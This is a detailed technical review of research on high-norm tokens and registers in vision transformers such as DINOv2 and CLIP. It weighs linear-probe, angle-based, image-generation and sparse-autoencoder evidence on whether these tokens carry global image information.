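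In a Base ViT, the Point-in-Box score barely moved, from about 42 to 44 percent, while classification accuracy rose steadily. The class token thus resembled background patches from the beginning of training. Shi and colleagues regard high norms as a late symptom of the same tendency. But their curves don't include norms, so we can't tell from them when the high-norm tokens appeared in this model. An early background bias followed by late growth in norm would be consistent with what happened in DINOv2-g, but the bias and the norms were measured in different models.

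"Sufficiently trained" therefore fairly describes one DINOv2 run, but it is hard to test as a general condition because it doesn't specify in advance how much training is sufficient.

### What differs between DINO and DINOv2

DINO has no high-norm tokens, but its successor, DINOv2, does. Almost everything changed between the two models, so it is hard to tell from comparing them which change is the cause.

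DINOv2 added the loss on hidden patches and trained on 142 million images, up from the 1.3 million ImageNet images used for DINO. (Baxevanakis and colleagues list the larger dataset for both models, which looks like a mistake, since Oquab and colleagues assembled it for DINOv2, two years after DINO.) The largest vision transformer grew from Base to giant. Training length is hard to compare because DINO passed over a small dataset hundreds of times, whereas DINOv2 had more than a hundred times as many different images to draw on.

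Darcet and colleagues compared a Base DINO model with the giant DINOv2 model, and this difference in size undermines much of the comparison. Base is the only size at which we can compare the two methods directly, and neither produces high-norm tokens there. DINO's maps may look clean only because none of these studies examined a Large DINO model, rather than because of its loss or data.

This changes how we should read Darcet and colleagues' claim that DINO is the exception among vision transformers. The contrast is sharper at size Base, where OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have high-norm tokens and both DINO and DINOv2 lack them. Something about training with labels or text seems to produce these tokens in smaller models. It could again be the loss, the data, the length of training or a combination.

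Comparisons across families do rule out several candidates as necessary conditions:

- The loss on hidden patches is not necessary, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III don't use it. It isn't sufficient either, since the Base DINOv2 model has no outliers.
- The particular collection of 142 million images is not necessary. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in a Large DINOv2 model that they trained on ImageNet-22k, and in an OpenCLIP model that they trained on licensed images and texts from Shutterstock.
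- A very large dataset is not necessary for supervised models, because Shi and colleagues report high norms in a ViT trained on the 1.2 million labeled images of ImageNet-1k.
- DINOv2's final phase at high resolution cannot be the cause, because the outliers are there long before it begins.

A factor that isn't necessary in general may still matter in one family of models. For example, the loss on hidden patches might produce high-norm tokens in large self-supervised models, while something else produces them in label-supervised models. Darcet and colleagues write that they could not fully determine which aspects of training were responsible.

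### Experiments that change one part of the model

Isolating a cause requires training the same model twice with a single difference and measuring the norms both times. Two recent studies come close to this, but both changed the architecture rather than the loss, the data or the length of training.

Siméoni and colleagues compared ways of preventing high-norm patches in their seven-billion-parameter model. They trained each version for 150,000 iterations with the same recipe. Adding four registers removed the high-norm patches, as it had in DINOv2. The other two versions modified the attention computation.

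The first of these, called attention bias, adds a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to every attention block. A query can then put some of its weight on k′, so the weights on the real tokens may sum to less than one:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j + a_i′ v′, with Σ_j a_ij + a_i′ = 1

This reduced the number of high-norm patches but left some of them in place. The second modification, value gating, simply adds a learned vector v′ to the output of attention and leaves the weights alone:

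output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j + v′, with Σ_j a_ij = 1

With value gating, there were no clear outliers, but patch norms were higher overall. The published norm plots cover only three images, so small differences between the versions may not be reliable. It is still reasonably clear that, with data, loss and training length fixed, a small change to attention can determine whether a separate group of high-norm tokens forms. Model size and training length therefore can't fully explain why these tokens appear.

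Shi and colleagues instead changed how the model forms its summary of the image. They see high-norm tokens as a by-product of "lazy aggregation". An image-level label doesn't specify where the object is, and attention can carry information about the object to any patch. Since most patches in a photograph are background, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to spread information about the object over the background patches and build the summary from those patches.

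Their remedy replaces the usual class token with a selective average. For every coordinate, it scores how stable each patch's value is when a low-pass filter smooths the patch's vector across its coordinates, then averages the values from the K highest-scoring patches. Models trained this way had no high norms, whether the training used labels or CLIP's image-text method. The Point-in-Box score rose from 42.7 to 55.1 percent with labels and from 39.8 to 50.1 percent with CLIP.

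This is good evidence that the way patches are combined into the summary affects the norms. We can't tell which part of the change was responsible, because the method both drops the learned class token and selects certain patches. Shi and colleagues also trained models with plain averaging, but they report accuracy and object localization for these, not norms. The hierarchical models Swin and PVT use a plain average and still have high-norm tokens, which suggests that dropping the class token wouldn't be enough to eliminate them.

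Two further experiments by Shi and colleagues address the proposed causes more directly. Enlarging the patches of a Base model from 16 to 28 pixels cut the proportion of background tokens by about 10 percent. The Point-in-Box score rose from 44 to 52 percent, and classification accuracy fell from 62 to 55 percent. In a Small model, they limited attention to local windows:

| Layers with window attention | Classification accuracy | Point-in-Box |
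|---|---|---|
| none | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| four of twelve | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| all | 63.9% | 59.8% |

These results support the idea that global attention and abundant background draw the summary toward background patches. We can't extend them to high norms, because the Point-in-Box score and the norms don't vary together. Registers removed the high norms from the label-supervised model, but its score fell slightly, from 42.7 to 41.5 percent. DINO scored only 45.3 percent and has no high-norm tokens, so a model can evidently have the background bias without them. Swin is further evidence that high norms need a separate explanation, since it has high-norm tokens even though all of its attention is limited to windows.

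Darcet and colleagues trained a Large DINOv2 model on ImageNet-22k, and it has high-norm tokens. The most useful next experiment would be to train it again without the loss on hidden patches, which would amount to training a Large DINO model on the same data. If the high-norm tokens disappeared, that loss would be a cause in self-supervised models. If they remained, DINO's clean maps would most likely be due to its small size or its smaller dataset, and a third run on ImageNet-1k could distinguish between these two explanations.

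## What linear probes read from high-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network discards local information, such as color and position, from a redundant patch's token and reuses the token to store information about the whole image. These are two separate claims, since either change could happen without the other, but later papers often repeat them as a single finding. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), for example, describes tokens that give up local detail "to encode global, image-level information". Separate experiments test the two claims, and the evidence that these tokens gain global information is much stronger than the evidence that they lose local information.

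### Position and pixels

Darcet and colleagues trained two linear probes on the patch tokens of DINOv2-g to test for local information. One predicts the position of a token's patch in the grid, which every token initially carries in its position embedding. The other predicts the patch's pixel values.

The position probe predicted the exact position of 41.7 percent of normal tokens and 22.8 percent of high-norm tokens. The mean distance between the predicted and true positions was 0.79 for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm tokens. The pixel reconstruction error was 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens.

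The distances differ far more than the accuracies. A correct prediction has a distance of zero, so we can get the average size of a miss by dividing by the share of wrong predictions:

normal: 0.79 / 0.583 ≈ 1.4
high-norm: 5.09 / 0.772 ≈ 6.6

If distance is measured in patches, the probe's wrong guesses for normal tokens usually landed next to the correct patch, while its wrong guesses for high-norm tokens landed in another part of the image.

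Even so, the high-norm tokens kept some information about their position, since a probe could not score 22.8 percent without it. On a 16 × 16 grid, a random guess would be right 0.4 percent of the time, and on a finer grid even less often. Always guessing a position where high-norm tokens are common would not do much better. A position that is high-norm in 20 percent of images would hold only about 3 percent of all high-norm tokens on the 16 × 16 grid (0.2 / (0.0237 × 256)).

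The error in reconstructing pixels was 37 percent higher for high-norm tokens than for normal tokens. This is surprising because high-norm tokens tend to come from plain patches, which a probe can reconstruct well from little more than a single color. Either the tokens no longer contained that color in a form the probe could recover, or the probe didn't suit them.

### One probe for two kinds of token

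The second possibility depends on which tokens Darcet and colleagues used to train the probe. They mention one model for each task but don't specify its training tokens. If they used all tokens, only about 2 percent of the training examples were high-norm.

To see why this matters, write a high-norm token as x = m + δ, where m is the average of all high-norm tokens and δ is what distinguishes this one from the rest. The probe then computes

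W x + b = (W m + b) + W δ

The first term is the same for every high-norm token. Training on normal tokens does almost nothing to keep this term small, so it may favor the same few positions every time and outweigh W δ. The probe would then fail even if δ contained the exact position.

Baxevanakis and colleagues fitted one local probe per task to all the tokens, stopped training when its validation score no longer improved, and then split the results by token type. Because 98 percent of the tokens were labeled normal, both the fit and the stopping point depended almost entirely on normal tokens.

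Neither study reports the obvious remedy, a second probe trained only on high-norm tokens. If this probe also did badly, the information would be missing, or at least not linearly readable. There would be plenty of training data, since if 2 percent of tokens are high-norm, the 1.2 million ImageNet training images provide an average of about 24,000 examples per grid position.

### Local information in other models

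Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated both local tests on DINOv2-g and five smaller models. Each cell in the table gives the result for normal tokens, then the result for the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms. The fourth column gives the mean position error of a probe that always picks the center of the image.

| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Mean position error | Always picking the center | Reconstruction error |
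|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 0.67 / 7.41 | 14.15 | 337 / 926 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8 / 8.2 | 3.87 / 6.38 | 5.35 | 573 / 984 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5 / 7.1 | 4.29 / 3.88 | 5.35 | 801 / 1,506 |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1 / 19.2 | 1.07 / 1.27 | 14.15 | 383 / 522 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 2.67 / 2.59 | 3.04 | 3,945 / 3,687 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 1.21 / 0 | 2.65 | 3,826 / 5,132 |

In DINOv2-g, position accuracy dropped even more than in the original study. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, the probe predicted position poorly from all tokens, so accuracy could not drop much for high-norm ones. In OpenCLIP, the probe found the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from normal ones, but its mean error was larger. In DeiT-III, its accuracy was half a point lower on high-norm tokens, but its mean error was smaller. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the loss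 of local information extends to smaller models, but their position results don't support this. They attribute the better local information in DINOv2 to its training objective on hidden patches. This may also explain why position accuracy clearly drops only in DINOv2-g.

The pixel results are more consistent. In all four plain vision transformers, the tokens with the largest norms had higher reconstruction error. This includes the Small DINOv2 model, which has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so part of the gap must have another cause.

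We can estimate how large that part is. The replication appears to report the square of the error used in the original study, because √337.2 is 18.36, almost exactly the original 18.38 for normal tokens. After we take square roots, the error for the longest tokens is 66 percent higher than for normal tokens in DINOv2-g, 37 percent higher in DeiT-III and 31 percent higher in OpenCLIP, compared with 17 percent higher in the Small DINOv2 model. The gap is therefore larger in the models with high-norm tokens, although not by a wide margin in OpenCLIP.

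Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute PVT-b2's perfect position score to the model's convolutions, which preserve spatial structure, and found that accuracy rose steadily with a token's norm. But PVT's output grid has only 49 tokens, so the 2 percent with the highest norms amounts to about one token per image. If that token sat at the same grid position in every image, the probe could score 100 percent by predicting that position for every high-norm token. Counting where the highest-norm tokens lie would show whether it does.

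Darcet and colleagues also ran the local probes on the normal tokens alone, in models trained with no registers and with four. Position accuracy was 66.3 percent without registers and 65.8 percent with them, and reconstruction error was 15.9 and 16.0. Normal tokens therefore don't seem to lose local information when high-norm tokens are present. Probe scores also depend heavily on the setup. Accuracy on normal tokens was 25 points higher here than in the first experiment, where the gap between normal and high-norm tokens was smaller than that.

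Ro and colleagues examined the link between a token and its patch without using a probe. They took two crops of the same image, the second shifted by one patch in each direction, and compared the area the crops share. Each patch in that area has the same pixels in both crops but a different position embedding, and the crops also differ in some of the patches at their edges. In CLIP models, the high-norm tokens often appeared at different patches in the two crops.

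The shift was measured by treating [CLS]'s attention to high-norm tokens as a distribution over the grid and computing how far, on average, that attention had to move to turn one crop's distribution into the other's. For a Base CLIP model, the distance was 5.4 patches on a 13 x 13 grid. Two patches picked at random from that grid are nearly 7 patches apart on average, so the high-norm tokens moved almost as far as if their positions had been picked at random. A patch's own pixels therefore don't determine whether its token becomes high-norm. This fits the idea that the token no longer represents its patch, but the result doesn't measure what the token contains.

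### One token for the whole image

To test how well tokens capture global information, Darcet and colleagues ran the images of 14 classification datasets through DINOv2-g and kept one token per image, chosen at random from either the high-norm or the normal tokens. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the image's category from that token. They did the same with [CLS] for comparison.

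This design avoids the main weakness of the local probes. It trains the classifier for high-norm tokens on high-norm tokens, so their rarity is not a problem.

The share of the gap to [CLS] that high-norm tokens close is

(high-norm − normal) / ([CLS] − normal)

| Dataset | [CLS] | Normal token | High-norm token | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% | 16% |
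| Aircraft | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% | 88% |
| Cars | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% | 92% |

The Aircraft result is the most convincing because the categories are airplane variants that often differ only in small details, and a patch of empty sky contains no clue to the variant. If a token from such a patch lets a linear classifier identify the variant in 79 percent of images, information about the airplane must have reached the token through attention. The random choice of token made little difference, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for both token types. Darcet and colleagues ran a second test on Aircraft with a model they had trained themselves and got 84.6 percent accuracy for [CLS], 15.5 for normal tokens and 73.3 for high-norm tokens, which closes 84 percent of the gap between normal tokens and [CLS].

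Normal tokens also contain global information. A linear probe on a single normal token reached 97.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad categories, and 65.8 percent on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Normal and high-norm tokens differ only in how much global information they contain, and the difference is largest where the categories are hardest to tell apart.

### Why the ImageNet results disagree

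High-norm tokens closed at least 88 percent of the gap on 12 of the 14 datasets, and on two of these (Caltech-101 and VOC) they scored slightly above [CLS]. The exceptions were ImageNet, at 16 percent, and Places205, a collection of scenes, at 15 percent.

Jiang and colleagues got a very different result on ImageNet with DINOv2-L. Linear probe accuracy was 85.6 percent for [CLS], 73.3 percent for a token from the center of the image and 84.5 percent for a high-norm token. The high-norm token's accuracy was thus 91 percent of the way from the center token's to that of [CLS].

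Their baseline uses a central token, which is more likely to lie on the subject than a random normal token. This may explain why the baseline scored 73.3 percent rather than 65.8. It can't explain the disagreement, which comes from the scores for high-norm tokens, 84.5 percent against 69.0. Using 65.8 in the calculation for DINOv2-L raises the share only from 91 to 94 percent.

The models also differ in size, but if the smaller one stored more category information in its high-norm tokens, we would expect a similar difference on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues measured 93.4 percent accuracy for [CLS], 88.1 for the central token and 92.8 for the high-norm token. The high-norm token therefore closes 89 percent of the gap between the central token and [CLS], compared with 94 percent for DINOv2-g. The two studies have similar results on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet, which suggests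 that the difference comes from how they trained the classifiers on a large dataset. Places205, the other exception in the original study, is also very large.

The replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues supports this explanation. They took 200,000 ImageNet images that each contained at least one high-norm token and trained classifiers on [CLS], a random normal token or a random high-norm token from each image. The next table compares their results with the two earlier ones.

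| Model | Study | [CLS] | Normal token | High-norm token | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | Darcet and colleagues | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% | 16% |
| DINOv2-g | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% | 58% |
| DINOv2-L | Jiang and colleagues | 85.6% | 73.3% (central) | 84.5% | 91% |
| DeiT-III Medium | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% | 82% |
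| OpenCLIP Base | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% | 62% |
| DINOv2 Small | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% | 7% |
| Swin-S | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 82.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 26% |
| PVT-b2 | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 80.9% | 69.3% | 63.5% | none |

The first two rows describe the same architecture and dataset, but the share of the gap closed is 16 percent in one and 58 percent in the other. The way the classifier is trained evidently has a large effect, so the exact shares on ImageNet shouldn't be taken too seriously, although the direction is the same in both studies.

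The length of the vectors could be part of the reason. In ordinary gradient descent, one training step on a token x changes the classifier's score for that token in proportion to ‖x‖². The high-norm tokens of DINOv2-g are roughly ten times as long as normal tokens, so without rescaling, the same learning rate changes their scores roughly 100 times as much. A rate that suits normal tokens may be much too high for high-norm ones. LayerNorm equalizes the lengths, but if a few coordinates account for most of a token's norm, it shrinks the others, and the classifier then needs larger weights to use them. In DINOv2-L, the norms drop again in the last layer, so a classifier trained on the final output would have less of this problem. This may be why its high-norm tokens did so well on ImageNet, but nobody has tested this by rescaling the tokens of DINOv2-g and retraining the classifier.

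Among the smaller models, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP show the same pattern as DINOv2-g. In DINOv2 Small, the difference was only 1.4 points, as we would expect if its highest-norm tokens are ordinary ones. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker et al., 2025) also reported high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small, so the Medium model is not the only one in that family to have them.

In two hierarchical models, linear probes did worse on the highest-norm tokens than on normal ones (PVT-b2) or only slightly better (Swin-S). For these models, the [CLS] column gives the average of all the final tokens. The claim that high-norm tokens hold global information therefore applies to the plain vision transformers with such tokens that these studies tested, but not to every network with unusually high-norm tokens.

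### More information or less noise

If a probe fits high-norm tokens badly, their scores will be too low. Poor fit may therefore explain part of the apparent loss of local information, while the classification scores are more likely to understate the global information in these tokens. This is the main reason to trust the claim about global information more than the one about local information.

However, a high classification score doesn't necessarily mean that a token contains more global information than a normal one. A classifier trained on random normal tokens may be given a piece of fuselage from one image and a strip of runway from the next, and this local variation can make the global information harder to read. If high-norm tokens have lost their local content, the same amount of global information might be easier to read from them. The loss of local content would then account for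 part of the evidence that they hold more global information.

Averaging several normal tokens from each image before training the classifier could separate the two explanations, because it cancels much of the local variation. If accuracy on Aircraft rose from 17 percent to nearly 79, the normal tokens must already have contained most of the information. A small rise would suggest that the high-norm tokens hold more.

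### Readable information and used information

Probes also can't show whether the network itself uses the information. Darcet and colleagues interpret high-norm tokens as places where the network stores global information and retrieves it later. But they probe the tokens at the output, after the last attention block, when information can no longer pass to other tokens. The storage interpretation concerns tokens in the middle layers. In DINOv2-g, high-norm tokens stand out from about layer 15 of 40, which leaves about 25 layers in which attention could carry information from them to other tokens. Probing each of these layers would show when the global information appears and whether that is early enough for the network to use it.

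The information in high-norm tokens may also duplicate what [CLS] already contains. Baxevanakis and colleagues found weak evidence of this in models with registers, where adding the register tokens to [CLS] and the average patch token changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, make the same distinction for register tokens. They treat a probe score as a measure of what one method can read. They test use separately, by swapping register values and checking what changes in the image that a decoder reconstructs from the tokens. This shows that their decoder uses the registers, but the decoder is a separate network, trained afterwards.

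To find out what information a vision transformer uses, researchers have to change its tokens during the computation. Jiang and colleagues did this with CLIP on photographs containing misleading text. When they made the patches containing the text high-norm, the text caused far fewer errors.

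## Whether high-norm tokens carry image content or a fixed vector

A linear classifier can often identify the variant of an airplane from a single high-norm token of DINOv2-g. Yet Wang and colleagues concluded that the same model's high-norm tokens "primarily contain no input information, regardless of local or global". They based this on the tokens' directions, which hardly change from one image to the next.

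### The argument from angles

Wang and colleagues took 500 random images from the ImageNet validation set and compared the tokens in the last layer. Their argument has four steps, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. High-norm tokens are much longer than normal ones (434.0 against 57.6 on average).
2. The high-norm tokens of one image point in almost the same direction. The average angle between two of them was 3.1 degrees, against 72.8 degrees between all patch tokens of an image.
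3. This direction is almost the same in every image. Wang and colleagues averaged the high-norm tokens of each image, and the averages of two images differed by 5.5 degrees on average.
4. A vector that points in nearly the same direction for every image contains almost no information about the image.

They also predicted this direction from the network's weights alone, without using any image.

The first three steps are measurements, and I see no reason to doubt them. The fourth is weak because an angle measures the varying part of a vector only relative to the vector's length. High-norm tokens are so long that they can vary a lot even when the angle is small.

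### How much can vary within 5.5 degrees

We can estimate the size of the varying part with a calculation that Wang and colleagues did not make. Suppose that a high-norm token is the sum of a fixed vector of length c, the same for all images, and a part of length v that differs between images. Suppose also that the varying parts are perpendicular to the fixed vector and to each other. The second assumption is mild, since two unrelated vectors with 1,536 coordinates are usually close to perpendicular. The angle θ between the tokens of two images then satisfies

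cos θ = c² / (c² + v²)

For small angles in radians, this is approximately θ ≈ √2 v / c. An angle of 5.5 degrees is 0.096 radians, so with c = 434,

v ≈ 434 × 0.096 / √2 ≈ 29

The varying part is about half as long as an entire normal token. The table applies the exact formula to all three angles.

| Vectors compared | Mean angle | Length of each vector | Length of the varying part |
|---|---|---|---|
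| High-norm tokens within an image | 3.1° | 434.0 | 17 |
| Per-image averages of high-norm tokens | 5.5° | 434.0 | 29 |
| All patch tokens within an image | 72.8° | 57.6 | 48 |

The angles of 3.1 and 72.8 degrees differ by a factor of 23, but the varying parts differ by only a factor of three. Most of the difference between the angles comes from the greater length of the high-norm tokens.

In the table, about three quarters of the variation among high-norm tokens (in squared length) is between images, and the rest is between tokens of the same image. We would expect this pattern if the tokens held mostly global information.

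These figures are rough because they use the average angle for every pair and leave out differences in length along the shared direction, which don't affect angles but could also carry information.

A fixed vector makes up most of the squared length of high-norm tokens, and the part that varies between images makes up only about 0.6 percent. That variation must come from the images, because a trained network involves no randomness when it processes them. The variation's small share doesn't limit a linear probe, because the probe's constant term can cancel the fixed vector.

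The calculation shows only that the tokens vary enough to carry information about the image. A varying part of length 29 could reflect something as simple as the image's brightness. The probes show that it contains more than that. Classifiers given high-norm tokens of DINOv2-g were right 68 to 69 percent of the time on ImageNet's thousand categories, while a classifier given the same vector for every image would be right about 0.1 percent of the time.

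LayerNorm rescales every token to a length of about 39 before applying the learned scale γ. This would shrink the image-dependent part of a high-norm token from 29 to 2.7, but the part that distinguishes normal tokens from each other only from 48 to 33. Image information that a probe can easily recover from a high-norm token may therefore have little effect on the next block, unless γ or the block's weights amplify it.

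### Register tokens are nearly constant too

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that the highest-norm token is also nearly constant across images in the giant DINOv2 model with trained registers. In the second-to-last layer, the same register had the highest norm for every image, about ten times that of the other tokens. Its average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989, or an angle of about 2.7 degrees. By the formula above, the varying part is about 3 percent of the register's length, or roughly a third of the length of an ordinary token.

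When Lappe and Giese plotted the register's 100 largest coordinates, a few were far larger than the rest. These dominate the cosine similarity, so it reveals little about the others. Attention compares queries and keys rather than these raw vectors, and the matrices that compute the queries and keys can suppress the largest coordinates. LayerNorm, which is applied before those matrices, already made the extreme coordinates much smaller. Dividing a token by its standard deviation shrinks all its coordinates by the same factor, so the change in their relative sizes must come mainly from γ, LayerNorm's learned scale for each coordinate.

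This explains how the network could read image content from a nearly constant token, but doesn't show that it does. Lappe and Giese also let [CLS] attend only to the registers in the last attention block. In the giant model, the output was closer to normal than when [CLS] could attend only to patches. This suggests that the registers hold image content, but it isn't conclusive, because [CLS] could produce different outputs even from fixed registers by changing its attention weights.

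Drexlin and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They trained a decoder to reconstruct 256 x 256 pixel images from the four registers of a Base DINOv2 model, without patch tokens or [CLS]. Their examples include a honeycomb texture, the lighting of a cinema and an obelisk against a blue sky. If all four registers were fixed, the decoder would produce the same picture every time. But the image content may be in registers with ordinary norms, since Sun and colleagues found massive activations in only one register of the giant model.

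### Swapping the source image in image generation

If high-norm tokens were fixed vectors, it would not matter which image a token came from. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*. Their experiment used test-time registers, extra tokens that take over the activations that would otherwise create high-norm patch tokens.

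Hong and colleagues used an image generator that represents a picture as a short sequence of tokens (32 in the main experiment) from a fixed codebook. A frozen decoder turns the tokens into pixels. They extracted a register from an image with DINOv2-L, matched it to the nearest codebook entry and inserted that entry as the first token. An optimizer then adjusted only this token to make the picture fit a text prompt. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

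| Inserted token | FID |
|---|---|
| none | 21.2 |
| random vector | 22.5 |
| [CLS] | 20.5 |
| test-time register, method of Jiang and colleagues | 21.5 |
| trained register | 20.4 |
| modified test-time register, from the same image | 20.1 |
| modified test-time register, from another image of the same class | 20.6 |
| modified test-time register, from a random image | 21.1 |

The modified version builds the register from layers and neurons chosen by a different rule. With this version, a register from the same image improved FID by 1.1, while one from a random image improved it by only 0.1. A fixed vector would have matched the same codebook entry each time and given the same score regardless of the source.

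The differences are small, though, and the paper's results appear quite noisy. In a supplementary comparison, the FID without an inserted token is 21.2 for DINOv2 and 21.7 for OpenCLIP. These should be identical, because the generator uses the vision transformer only to compute the inserted token. The unexplained difference of 0.5 is as large as the gap between a register from the same image and one from the same class. The modified register also scores 20.3 instead of 20.1 in the table that tests its components.

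The unmodified test-time register is the closest of these to an ordinary high-norm token, and its FID was slightly worse than with no inserted token. Hong and colleagues write that all the meaningful priors improved FID, which doesn't match this result. They varied the source image only for the modified version, but their linear probe on the unmodified register reached 84.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the average of the patch tokens, so that register does vary with the image. The worse FID may mean that the information doesn't transfer well to the generator's codebook.

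Hong and colleagues propose that registers hold smooth, scene-level properties such as lighting and layout. To test this, they treated a register's coordinates as a signal and measured how much of its energy lay in the low frequencies. This measure is doubtful because the coordinates have no natural order. Shuffling them and rearranging the network's weights to match would leave its output unchanged.

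They then correlated two versions of the measure with the share of low frequencies in the image's pixels. The rank correlations were 0.22 and 0.19 for DINOv2 and 0.14 and 0.11 for OpenCLIP. These are too low to support the claim that registers mainly encode smooth image structure. But over 1,000 images they are clearly above zero, so the register cannot be the same for every image.

### Splitting the tokens into features

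Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study what high-norm tokens contain. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a token's vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each dictionary vector, called a feature, by looking at the images or patches that activate it most strongly.

Ro and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the last-layer patch tokens of three CLIP models. Each autoencoder had 24,576 or 32,768 features, with about 30 active per token on average. To separate local features from global ones, they repeated their shifted-crop test on the five images that most activated each feature and measured how far the feature's activation moved.

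A feature that responds to a dog's ear should stay active on the patches that show the ear. Ro and colleagues treat features that are stable in this way as local, and features whose activation jumps to other patches as global. The next table shows how strongly each group responded to each kind of token.

| CLIP model | Feature group | Activation on normal tokens | Activation on high-norm tokens |
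|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16-pixel patches | unstable ("global") | 1.66 | 83.45 |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | stable ("local") | 31.51 | 10.39 |
| Large, 14-pixel patches | unstable ("global") | 2.69 | 171.55 |
| Large, 14-pixel patches | stable ("local") | 52.44 | 25.40 |
| Large, 336-pixel images | unstable ("global") | 8.94 | 173.65 |
| Large, 336-pixel images | stable ("local") | 50.89 | 89.31 |

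In all three models, the unstable features respond far more strongly to high-norm tokens than to normal ones. The stable features respond less strongly to high-norm tokens in the first two models but more strongly in the third. Ro and colleagues suggest that the third model has local features for plain background, which its high-norm tokens share.

The strong response of the unstable features doesn't show that high-norm tokens hold global information. High-norm tokens often move to other patches when the crop shifts, so a feature that represented only their fixed vector would move with them, and the method would classify it as global. The table would therefore look much the same if the tokens contained nothing but a fixed vector.

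The images that activate a feature most strongly are better evidence, because they should have content in common if the feature represents that content. For the unstable features, Ro and colleagues found that some sets of these images were broadly related, while others had little in common. This suggests that some of the features represent image content and others reflect the fixed vector, but Ro and colleagues based this on examples and gave no count of either kind.

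They also removed each group of features from all patch tokens, averaged the tokens of each image and trained a classifier on ImageNet. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| CLIP model | Nothing removed | Unstable features removed | Stable features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| Large, 14-pixel patches | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Large, 336-pixel images | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

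Removing the unstable features improved accuracy slightly in every model. We would expect this if they mostly added a fixed vector to the average, but also if they held global information that the other features duplicate. The high accuracy without the stable features doesn't settle the question either, because the classifier may have used what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. That part remained after the removal and made up 10 to 18 percent of the variance across all tokens.

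Ro and colleagues extended the analysis to DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP2, another family trained on images and texts. In the Base model of each, the highest-norm tokens again had the least stable features. For DINOv2 Base, they used the second-to-last layer and a norm cutoff of 100, so high-norm tokens seem to exist inside that model, even though Darcet and colleagues found none at the output of a Base DINOv2 model.

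The fixed vector also makes it hard to judge how well an autoencoder works. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this problem in language models, where massive activations can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction.

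A similar problem probably affects the results for high-norm tokens. Ro and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.999 between the high-norm tokens of DINOv2-g and their reconstructions. Given the lengths estimated above, an autoencoder that always returned the average high-norm token would score about 0.997. Because the reported 0.999 is rounded, the reconstructions could leave between a sixth and a half of the variation unexplained.

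Delisle and Tan also found that retraining the autoencoder often produced different features. In several models, about 47 of the 50 features with the greatest effect on the model's output had no match in a second run. To reduce this, they remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the proportion of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The same procedure would suit high-norm tokens well, because the autoencoder would then have to describe only the part that varies.

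### Global content or background texture

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) examined what these tokens contribute to vision-language models, in which a language model receives the patch tokens of a vision transformer. It decoded the vision transformer's attention sinks into distributions over words and found coarse, high-level content. This agrees with the probes, although part of the analysis is qualitative and the paper selects tokens by attention.

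Varma and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained one autoencoder on the highest-norm tokens of the Small DINOv2 model and another on the registers of a Small model that has them. For each feature, they had Gemma 3, a model that accepts images and text, describe the nine patches with the strongest activation. The descriptions linked the register features to high-level concepts and the features of the high-norm tokens to backgrounds and textures. Varma and colleagues call the high-norm tokens a "texture sink".

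This method could miss global information even in a model that has it. Suppose that a token on a patch of sky contains information about an airplane elsewhere in the image. Gemma 3 receives the patch, so it describes sky whatever the token contains. High-norm tokens tend to lie on plain background, so we would expect descriptions of background and texture whether or not the tokens contain global information. Registers have no patch of their own, so their descriptions must depend on other parts of the image. Varma and colleagues also compared the features with text concepts in CLIP's vector space and report that the results agreed, but give no figure for the agreement.

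Varma and colleagues also conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as those of high-norm tokens, because removing the five most active features reduced similarity to the original representation by 48.17 percent for registers and 0.31 percent for high-norm tokens. But these figures come from different models. Removing features from an autoencoder trained on all tokens reduced similarity by 7.86 percent in the model with registers and 0.65 percent in the one without. Compared with these controls, the reduction was about six times as large for registers and about half as large for high-norm tokens.

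Removing the five least active register features reduced similarity by 47.05 percent, almost as much as removing the five most active. Varma and colleagues attribute this to a threshold beyond which the registers stop working. A simpler explanation may be that the two sets overlap. A figure caption in the paper gives the number of active features per token as six. If the five least active features were chosen from those six, the two sets would share four features, and similar results would be expected.

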